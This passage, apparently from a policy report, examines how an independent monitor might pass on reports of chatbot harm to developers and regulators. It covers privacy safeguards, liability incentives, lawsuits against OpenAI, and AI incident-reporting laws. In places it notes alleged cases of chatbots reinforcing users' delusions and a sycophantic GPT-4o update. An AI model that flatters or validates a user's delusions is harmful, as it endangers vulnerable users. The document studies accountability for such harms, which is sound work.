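Including or leaving out the paramedic's report can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more protection. For a simple count, the monitor can get this guarantee by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, whose average size, ignoring the sign, is 1/ε.

With ε = 1, the noisy count is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time. A true count of 40 would usually appear as between 37 and 43, which is good enough for most purposes, but a true count of 1 could easily appear as 0 or 3. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the monitor had a report about the paramedic could become at most 73% sure after seeing the figure. With ε = 0.1, they could become at most 52.5% sure, but the figure would be off by 10 on average, which would make a count of 40 nearly useless.

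This guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, so it protects him from his colleagues and the developer as well as from strangers. It weakens if the monitor repeatedly publishes the same count with fresh noise, because a reader can average the results. It also covers only the published figures, not a transcript that the monitor sends separately.

### Reading without copying

The monitor could also let an engineer read the transcript on its own computer, with a staff member present and no way to copy the text. Wen and Li have chosen a similar approach for their invented interviews, which they are not releasing. They are designing a service that would let researchers run tests under controlled access.

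Supervised access keeps the transcript away from strangers and, unless the engineer knows the paramedic, from acquaintances. It doesn't prevent the developer from identifying the paramedic, because an engineer could remember the sentence about the sirens and search for it back at the office. The monitor can make this less likely by showing only the twenty relevant messages, but the engineer may well remember the strangest of them.

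The defences compare as follows.

| Defence | Stranger | Acquaintance | Developer with the original chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting names and places | Stops some | Stops few | Doesn't stop it |
| Paraphrasing | Stops more | Stops some | Stops only a search for exact words |
| Minimum group size for counts | Stops most | Stops most, if subtraction is impossible | Stops most, if subtraction is impossible |
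| Differential privacy for counts | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all, with a small ε |
| Supervised access | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all | Doesn't stop it |

Only the methods for counts offer much protection against the developer, and an engineer can't reproduce a fault from a count. If the monitor shares any of the conversation, it has to rely on the developer's promise not to look for the account without the paramedic's agreement. Outsiders can't normally check whether the developer has kept that promise. The monitor could ask the developer to log every search of its stored chats and let an independent auditor inspect the log, which would at least make a secret search riskier for whoever ran it.

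## Legal liability and the incentive to read reports

Anyone who sued the developer would also be interested in an auditor's log of searches, because it would show what the company looked for and when. The monitor's report could worry the company's lawyers even more, because once the developer has the sister's letter, it can no longer claim that nobody told it what its chatbot was doing.

### What a report changes in a lawsuit

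The law treats a company as knowing of a danger if someone told it (actual notice) or if a reasonably careful company would have found out (constructive notice). To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injury. A report matters most for proving the breach, because a company that knew of a danger has to explain why it did nothing.

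Reports mainly help the legal claims of people who are hurt after the developer receives them. The paramedic's sister wrote when he was already in hospital, so her letter can't show that the developer knew of the fault while he was using the chatbot. If another user had a similar breakdown three months later, that user's lawyers would want the letter as evidence that the developer already knew.

The earlier report also has to concern a similar danger. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while related state cases went ahead. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A letter about a man with delusions might therefore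 be weak evidence in a case about a killing.

The other user's lawyers could get the letter through discovery. A court might not accept it as proof that the chatbot made the paramedic ill, because it is hearsay, a statement made outside court. But the lawyers could still use it to show that someone had warned the company. A monitor can't prevent this by marking its reports "unverified". The company can't safely delete the reports either, because courts punish anyone who destroys evidence after a lawsuit becomes foreseeable.

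Ignoring a report can also lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Someone senior at the company must also have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A report that reached the head of safety therefore creates a greater risk of punitive damages than one that a support worker answered with a form letter. This gives executives a reason to avoid seeing reports, although they are the people who could order a fix.

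Fixing the problem carries less legal risk. American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, though California allows repairs as evidence in strict product liability cases, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence.

### When a company gains by not looking

In a hypothetical example, a developer must decide whether to pay staff $1 million to read a batch of harm reports. There is a one-in-four chance that the reports reveal a real fault, which would cost $12 million to fix, mostly in lost subscriptions. If the developer doesn't fix the fault, 15 more people will suffer losses averaging $2 million each, or $30 million in total.

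The table gives the company's expected cost under two legal rules, assuming that every injured person sues and that the court applies the rule correctly.

| What the company does | Liable only if it knew | Liable if it knew or should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't read the reports | $0 | $7.5 million |
| Reads them and fixes any fault | $4 million | $4 million |
| Reads them and does nothing | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |

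Reading the reports and fixing the fault costs $4 million, which is the cost of reading plus a quarter of the cost of the fix. It prevents $7.5 million of expected harm, a quarter of the users' losses, so it is worthwhile overall. But if the company is liable only for dangers it knew about, it saves $4 million by leaving the reports unopened, and its users bear the loss.

A "should have known" standard removes that gain, as long as injured people can usually prove their cases. If the company expects to pay in only half of them, ignoring the reports costs it $3.75 million, again slightly less than reading them. The two options cost the same when it expects to pay in about 53% of cases, or about 27% if punitive damages doubled each award.

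A duty to review reports works differently, because a regulator can enforce it before anyone proves an injury. American drug companies already must promptly review every side-effect report they receive, from any source. In the example, a regulator that caught half of the companies that ignored their reports would need to fine each one more than $8 million to make reading the reports cheaper than ignoring them.

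Strict liability for a defective design also removes most of the benefit of ignorance, because the injured person doesn't have to show what the company knew. In practice, the incentives are harder to calculate. The risk of bad publicity gives a company another reason to read reports. But if its engineers can't fix a fault, the company has a reason not to read reports about it, because anyone injured later could prove that it knew.

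### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a local news site.

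No court has yet found OpenAI liable in these cases. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because, it says, initial filings often leave out facts and circumstances.

One major dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the plaintiffs as applying familiar doctrines, such as strict product liability and negligence, to a new situation. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. If OpenAI wins that point, the plaintiffs will depend more on negligence, so what the company knew or should have known will matter more.

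The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers a suit by Allan Brooks, whose emails to OpenAI's support team got stock replies. He wrote them after he had recovered, so they can't show that OpenAI knew of the danger before ChatGPT misled him. They could be much more useful as evidence in a suit by someone who developed similar delusions later that year.

Lawsuits also give developers notice. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a case brought by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Mathias took his own life in April 2026, about eight months after Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over a similar death. His father can argue that OpenAI already had notice from the Raines' suit.

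Suing can be painful for families. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its response to the Raines included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", though it filed the transcripts under seal. The *Financial Times* reported that the company's lawyers also asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial. If the paramedic sued, his medical history, and perhaps his sister's letter, would be open to similar scrutiny.

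State governments are also using evidence of what companies knew to challenge their safety claims. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed suits accusing OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits draw on whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that the company should have been aware of the dangers. These claims, too, are still allegations. If forty families reported harm to a developer and it kept advertising its chatbot as safe, a state could use their reports as similar evidence.

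### A report that OpenAI answered

The clearest example of a report becoming evidence is the suit filed in April 2026 by a woman called Jane Doe, who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. The following account gives her side, as it comes from her lawyers' request for an emergency order, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026).

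In August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It rejected his appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. On 13 November Doe sent the company a Notice of Abuse. She named him, described the false psychological reports he was producing with ChatGPT and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more, and in January 2026 the police arrested him on four felony counts.

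Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI breached its duty of care partly by ignoring the notice, and they ask for the company's internal records about it. She is also seeking punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's reply to the notice may be her best evidence that someone there read it and understood how serious it was, and it is much stronger evidence than an automatic acknowledgement would have been.

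A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers, but didn't decide whether the company had been negligent. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports OpenAI's position that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That seems to conflict with the November reply, unless "the situation" means the man's release from custody, which a court ordered on 8 April. A monitor could prevent some of this confusion by numbering each report and asking the developer to confirm what it had received.

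### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The Tumbler Ridge suits concern OpenAI's internal flags rather than an outside report. By November 2026, victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia had filed 41 suits in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI should have warned the police about the killer's first account. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

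OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Sam Altman has apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police, but his apology doesn't settle whether the company had a legal duty to do so.

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia and citing the witnesses and records there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. On 18 November OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

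Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the California rule that therapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for the killer. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

If OpenAI had never reviewed the account, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that it should have, which is much harder than pointing to staff who wanted to call the police. A lawyer could therefore conclude that the company should review fewer conversations. If OpenAI won on the duty to warn, that incentive would weaken, but staff could also ignore a similar warning from a relative without the company having to compensate the victims.

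In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release on 8 December of most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosure of users' messages, applied to ChatGPT. She also noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the logs.

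The case was unusual because the user had died after a mass shooting and the press had already published some of the conversations. Even so, the paramedic should know that a court might one day publish a transcript he shares with a developer, and that the developer might be the only one arguing against publication.

### Privilege for safety work

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to address a similar fear in American hospitals. The act lets hospitals and doctors send accounts of errors to patient safety organisations, which study them and send back advice. Material that a hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged, so nobody can obtain it through discovery or use it in court, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases.

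The privilege doesn't cover medical records or documents that the hospital keeps for other reasons. An injured patient can therefore still prove what happened, but can't read the hospital's analysis of why it happened. Courts have had trouble deciding which documents are privileged. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that incident reports required by state law were not privileged, even if a hospital had also sent them to a patient safety organisation.

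In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation. Of those, 97% considered it valuable and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, and they don't measure how many patients avoided injury.

A similar law for AI would let engineers discuss candidly why the chatbot agreed with the paramedic. It wouldn't need to protect the sister's letter, which is more like a patient's complaint than the hospital's analysis.

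### Compensation without proof of fault

The 1986 Act that requires vaccine reports also created a compensation programme. A person who believes a covered vaccine injured them files a claim against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If their injury is in the official table and began within the listed period, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to show another cause. The awards are funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

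In return, the person must normally go through the programme before suing the manufacturer, and can receive at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. They can reject the award and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars claims over a vaccine's design.

The programme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. It is hard to say whether the programme made vaccines safer, because the same Act introduced the reporting duties and because many awards are settlements in which the government doesn't accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

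A fund for people harmed by chatbots could pay the paramedic without requiring him to prove what the developer knew, so the developer would have less reason to fear his sister's letter. But a flat levy on subscriptions would charge a careful company as much as a careless one. Someone would also have to decide which breakdowns qualified. That could be harder than identifying reactions to an injection, which doctors can often date, because a delusion may build up over weeks in someone who was already unwell.

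### Duties to tell a regulator

American product safety law counters the incentive to stay quiet more directly. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The rules give it 24 hours, though it can usually take up to ten working days to investigate first. They also treat the company as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so leaving complaints unread is no defence. Reporting is not an admission that the product is defective.

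This costs injured people nothing, but it doesn't compensate them. Some companies still delay reporting. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, agreed in 2023 to pay about $19 million over its handling of a treadmill that could pull people underneath. By the time it told the Commission, it had received more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. The penalty shows that a regulator can use customers' complaints to prove that a company reported late, but not how many other companies report on time because they fear a fine.

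The law was written for physical goods, and a chatbot probably does not count as one. A law that imposed the same duty on developers would still need to set how many reports of delusions make a reportable hazard.

### Liability after notice in Europe

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to let anyone report illegal content through an electronic form. If a notice is precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, the company counts as knowing about that content and can become liable for it unless it acts quickly. The company must also confirm receipt of the notice and tell the sender what it decided.

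The Act doesn't require hosts to monitor everything they store. But it removes one reason not to look for illegal content, because under Article 7 hosts don't lose their protection merely for doing so in good faith.

These rules fit the paramedic's case badly. A reply that encourages a delusion may be dangerous without being illegal, and it is unclear when a chatbot's own words count as content stored for a user. A legal duty to answer also doesn't guarantee a useful response, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate found when it received one reply to 20 reports.

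American copyright law has used a similar rule for much longer. The rule has led websites to routinely remove material after a complaint, including some complaints that are wrong. In 2016, Jennifer Urban and colleagues studied a large sample of these notices and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. A developer that became liable after every notice might likewise close a user's account to be safe, which would be a poor result for a paramedic who only wanted the chatbot fixed.

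The four tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Whom it mainly protects | What it costs injured people | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege for safety work | Hospitals and their staff | They can't see the hospital's analysis | Most hospitals that take part say it helps |
| No-fault compensation | Manufacturers, and people with a recognised injury | Limits on lawsuits and on awards for pain | Large payments, but no clear effect on safety |
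| Duty to tell a regulator | Future customers | Nothing, but it doesn't compensate them | Penalties for late reports, but no measure of injuries prevented |
| Liability after notice | People who report, and hosts that act quickly | They have to find and describe the problem themselves | Prompt removals in copyright, including mistaken ones |

### Whether to shield developers who accept reports

A law could bar the use of a monitor's reports in court against a developer that accepts them. Supporters can argue that a company has little reason to open a channel that mainly produces evidence against it. Engineers who fear discovery may also discuss a fault by phone or avoid recording their doubts, which leaves the next team no record to learn from. If legal protection led a company to fix a fault three months earlier, it could prevent harm to more people than a lawsuit would compensate.

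The objection is that the company may not fix anything without the threat of those lawsuits. Under a complete shield, a developer could ignore forty reports and still tell the next family harmed that it hadn't known about the problem. Unlike the FAA's promise to pilots, the shield would protect a company that hadn't reported anything itself. A company could also pass embarrassing documents through the monitor to make them privileged, unless the law excluded records that already existed, as the patient safety law does.

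Companies may also overestimate the legal risk of openness. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but admitting errors evidently didn't cause a surge in lawsuits.

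A narrower shield seems easier to defend. It would protect the engineers' analysis of a report, but not the report itself, the date it arrived or the developer's reply. It would apply only if the developer investigated and replied by a deadline. A later victim could then prove that the developer had received the sister's letter and ignored it. A developer that took the letter seriously could investigate without creating evidence for a plaintiff to use against it.

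Even a privilege for internal analysis might deprive victims of evidence. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, for example, rely on allegations about what staff recommended and managers refused. Lawmakers could make an exception for recommendations to warn someone about a specific threat, but staff might then become more careful about making them.

### Subpoenas and defamation

The monitor also takes on legal risks. If the paramedic sued, either side could subpoena the monitor for documents or testimony. The developer might look in his sister's letter for another explanation of his illness, such as a family history of psychosis or weeks of night shifts. The FDA's 1995 rule protects the names of people who report side effects of medicines, but no equivalent rule covers reports about chatbots.

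A promise of confidentiality may not protect records from a subpoena. Boston College recorded interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries, many of whom believed that nobody would release the tapes while they were alive. American courts ordered the college to hand over some of the interviews for a British murder investigation. AI companies also use subpoenas. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent them to several nonprofits that had criticised it.

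American researchers can sometimes get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which lets them refuse to disclose identifiable information about study participants. The certificate covers research, so it may not protect a campaign group that forwards complaints. For most monitors, the best protection is to keep less data. Before any dispute begins, a monitor can set a fixed date for deleting names and transcripts, though it has to stop deleting relevant files once it receives a subpoena.

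Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, is a smaller risk when the monitor writes only to the developer, because a statement can't defame a company if only the company receives it. The risk grows if the monitor also sends the report to a regulator or publishes it, though the law often gives some protection to honest complaints to the authorities. It is much safer to write "His sister reports that the chatbot told him to stop sleeping" than "the chatbot made him psychotic".

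The monitor could also defame the people in the report. A former partner might falsely describe the user as violent, and the monitor could share responsibility if it repeated the claim to others. American law generally protects websites from liability for publishing other people's words, but not for summaries their own staff write.

### Illegal images and danger to life

Sexual images of children are the one kind of evidence a monitor must not collect. Possessing them is a serious crime in most countries, and the law often covers realistic images made by AI. American federal law offers a narrow defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. Good intentions alone are not a defence, so FLARE-AI stops the form when a reporter mentions such material.

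A monitor can avoid most of this risk by refusing image uploads. If an image arrives anyway, staff shouldn't copy it or forward it to the developer, because distributing it is another crime. They should restrict access to the file and call the police or a specialist hotline. Written descriptions can also be illegal in some countries, including Canada, so the monitor needs local legal advice before it accepts transcripts.

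The law on danger to life is less strict. In most American states, a stranger has no general duty to rescue someone or warn them of a threat. But some states require everyone to report suspected child abuse, and a doctor or therapist on the monitor's staff may have additional professional duties. A monitor can also take on a duty by promising help that people then rely on. If it states on its form that staff read every message within an hour, the sister of someone in danger may wait for an answer instead of calling an ambulance.

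The monitor then has the same incentive as the developer to leave reports unread, since it could be liable for ignoring a threat it has read. It should say on the form that it isn't an emergency service, give an emergency number, and state how often staff check for new reports. It should also screen each report for immediate danger on arrival, even if nobody will study the full report for months.

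## The regulator's place between monitor and developer

After checking a report for immediate danger, a monitor must decide whether a regulator should see it. Unlike a monitor, a regulator may be able to demand the paramedic's chat records or fine the developer for ignoring a warning. But a regulator can also leave his sister's report unread for months. The monitor has four possible routes.

| Route | Who can delay or suppress the report | Who checks the developer's response | If the regulator lacks staff or legal power |
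|---|---|---|---|
| To the developer only | The developer | The monitor, which can't demand evidence | It makes no difference |
| To the regulator, which forwards it | The regulator, then the developer | The regulator | The developer may never receive the report |
| To both at once | Neither can do so alone | The regulator and the monitor | The developer still has the report, but only the monitor follows it up |
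| To a shared register that each reads at its own level of access | Whoever runs the register | Anyone with enough access | Others can still read the report, but nobody can force the developer to answer |

American regulators of consumer products and consumer finance already forward complaints to companies, usually within days. The AI laws passed so far mostly require companies to report on themselves.

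### What nine other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting systems in nine American industries along seven dimensions. The industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account |
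| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees or governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the danger has developed | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

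Few systems pursue both policy goals, because the goals usually call for different designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another in which citizens' reports can lead to an audit. The conflict is milder for a harm monitor. The risk that the developer will be fined wouldn't deter the paramedic's sister, though it could make the developer less frank in its reply.

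In the nine industries, regulators generally receive the reports that companies must file by law, along with reports from the public. Agencies without regulatory powers, such as NASA in aviation, mostly handle voluntary reports from companies and their employees. Wei and Heim cite evidence that public reports to regulators have made products safer. They also warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

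People rarely report problems to regulators. In a European Commission poll, consumers reported problems with products to the shop or service provider 81% of the time and to the manufacturer 26% of the time, but to a government agency only 10% of the time. A monitor could therefore pass on many cases that a regulator would otherwise never hear about.

Eight of the nine industries have other reporting systems alongside their independent databases. A good database also needs companies and government to contribute. The national directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations, whereas most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

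The right degree of anonymity depends on who is reporting and what they fear. Fear of reprisals is a major reason people don't report, and it persists even when reports are fully anonymous. But anonymous reports can be less reliable, and investigators may have no way to ask the reporter questions. Wei and Heim think anonymity can suit citizens and other outsiders when the goal is accountability. Companies that must report by law usually have to identify themselves, at least to the recipient. A monitor that acts as a confidential intermediary would give the sister a middle option.

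Copying a successful design doesn't guarantee that it will be widely used. The American rail regulator modelled a confidential reporting scheme on NASA's and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs and benefits of reporting systems, so their comparison is a better guide to what industries do than to which design prevents the most harm.

### What AI laws require in December 2026

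In July 2025, when Wei and Heim surveyed the field, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident with a known or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, though it seems to bind nobody yet |
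| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No single event | Once a year | Reports begin on 1 July 2027 |
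| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the article's duty to report. The EU amended the Act in July, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments don't change dates they don't specifically address. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that determines which systems count as high-risk. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products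 such as lifts and medical devices. Until that part applies, the duty to report is formally in force, but it isn't clear which systems it covers.

Even in 2028, Article 73 probably won't cover the paramedic's breakdown, because ordinary conversation isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Where it does apply, a company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The European Commission has drafted a form for these reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). If a monitor used the same headings, a regulator could more easily match the monitor's reports with a company's.

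Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots. It covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires companies to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to this article.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign it have 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health and 10 days to report a death. They also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, including media reports and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

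California's SB 53 is mostly about catastrophes. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Critical safety incidents under the law include harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. One man's admission to hospital with delusions would almost certainly not qualify as a critical safety incident. The law's 24-hour warning goes to law enforcement, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

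SB 243 comes closer to the paramedic's situation, since it covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The figures won't show what happened after a referral, and they won't include the paramedic if he never mentioned suicide.

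The New York bill that Wei and Heim described would have sent reports to the state's attorney general, but the final law sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York took much of its final wording from California, so the paramedic's case would probably fall outside this law too.

The laws also differ in what outsiders can do.

| Law | Can the public or a monitor report? | Confidentiality | What comes back |
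|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, anyone can complain about a breach of the Act | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The regulator can order the company to fix a breach, but the Act promises the monitor no reply |
| SB 53 | Yes, through a state website | Reports are exempt from public records requests | No individual reply, but an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
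| SB 243 | No, though injured people can sue | Companies must leave out anything that identifies users | The state publishes the companies' figures |

New York will probably handle outside reports much as California does. California takes reports from the public and developers through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's web page for the system, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. The state must review developers' reports, but it "may" review the public's. It can share reports with other parts of government and doesn't have to send them to the developer.

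The industry treats reporting and sharing as separate activities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body and describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, adds that companies may also brief governments voluntarily and informally. A monitor that wants its report to reach the developer therefore can't assume that telling a government is enough.

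### Writing only to the developer

Writing directly to the developer is the quickest way to reach an engineer, and it works equally well however few staff the regulator has. It may also suit a family that fears the authorities. The monitor could send the summary of the paramedic's case on Monday and have an answer by the end of the week, if the developer chose to reply.

In Europe, reporting to the developer may still bring in the regulator. The deadlines in the code of practice run from the day a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. If the monitor wrote to OpenAI about a man who went into hospital after six weeks of using ChatGPT, the company might have 15 days to tell the AI Office.

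However, the company first has to accept that its model contributed to the harm, and it has an obvious reason to doubt this. The monitor might not know what the company decided, but it could ask whether the company had filed a report, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to write to the AI Office directly.

### Going through the regulator

A monitor that prefers to report to a regulator has to find the right one. In Europe, the July amendments settled this for most popular chatbots. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now enforces the Act against systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is one such system, but a national authority would normally be responsible for a small company's chatbot built on an OpenAI model.

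Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* reproduces the rule that lets any person or organisation complain. The AI Office can act on such a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. The European Commission tells the public that complaints from individuals are "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

The complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, though, not just harm. The paramedic's sister might cite the ban on AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting certain vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that agrees too readily with a delusional user breaks that rule. A monitor with forty similar cases would have a better chance of persuading the AI Office to find out.

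Under the amended Act, the AI Office has powers that a monitor lacks. It can inspect a company's premises and order the company to explain how its system works and to preserve records. A preservation order could save the paramedic's conversation from routine deletion, but it might also override his wish to have it deleted. A company that refuses to comply risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

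The AI Office can set the report aside much more easily. If a national authority asks it to look into a company, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, or explain why not. The Act sets no such deadline for a complaint from the public. A monitor could try to persuade its national authority to make the request, but the AI Office would answer the authority, not the monitor. Four months is also a long time when chatbots can change within days. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in less than a week.

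Staff shortages could make the wait longer. The Act requires EU countries to give their authorities enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, and to report on their resources every two years. But the European Union admits in the July amendments that national governments were late in setting up the system. The AI Office can charge a company for the cost of dealing with its breaches, but this helps only after the office has found a breach.

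The sister also can't assume that the developer will never see what she wrote. A company under investigation has a right to see the AI Office's file, apart from confidential information and internal documents. Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024) describes officials' wider duty of confidentiality, which explicitly protects trade secrets. To be safe, the monitor should leave out the sister's and brother's names, mark sensitive details as confidential and ask how the AI Office will handle them.

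An American monitor would find it harder to choose a recipient, because no federal agency supervises chatbots as a whole. Wei and Heim illustrate the lack of coordination with cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements. They contrast this with the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of incident and sends each to the right agency, such as oil spills to the environmental regulator and train accidents to the rail regulator. A similar office for AI could send the paramedic's case to a health agency and a false arrest to a civil rights agency.

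Without such an office, the report may reach officials who can't act on it. California's emergency office could receive the sister's account through its portal, decide that it isn't a critical safety incident and close the file without telling the developer. A forwarding deadline like the one in product safety would prevent this. Until an AI law includes one, a monitor that uses this route should tell the regulator that it will write to the developer directly after, say, thirty days.

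### Telling both at once

If the monitor sends its report to the developer and the regulator on the same day, the developer can start work while the regulator decides whether to get involved. The regulator's dated copy also makes it harder for the developer to deny having received the report, even if the regulator never opens it.

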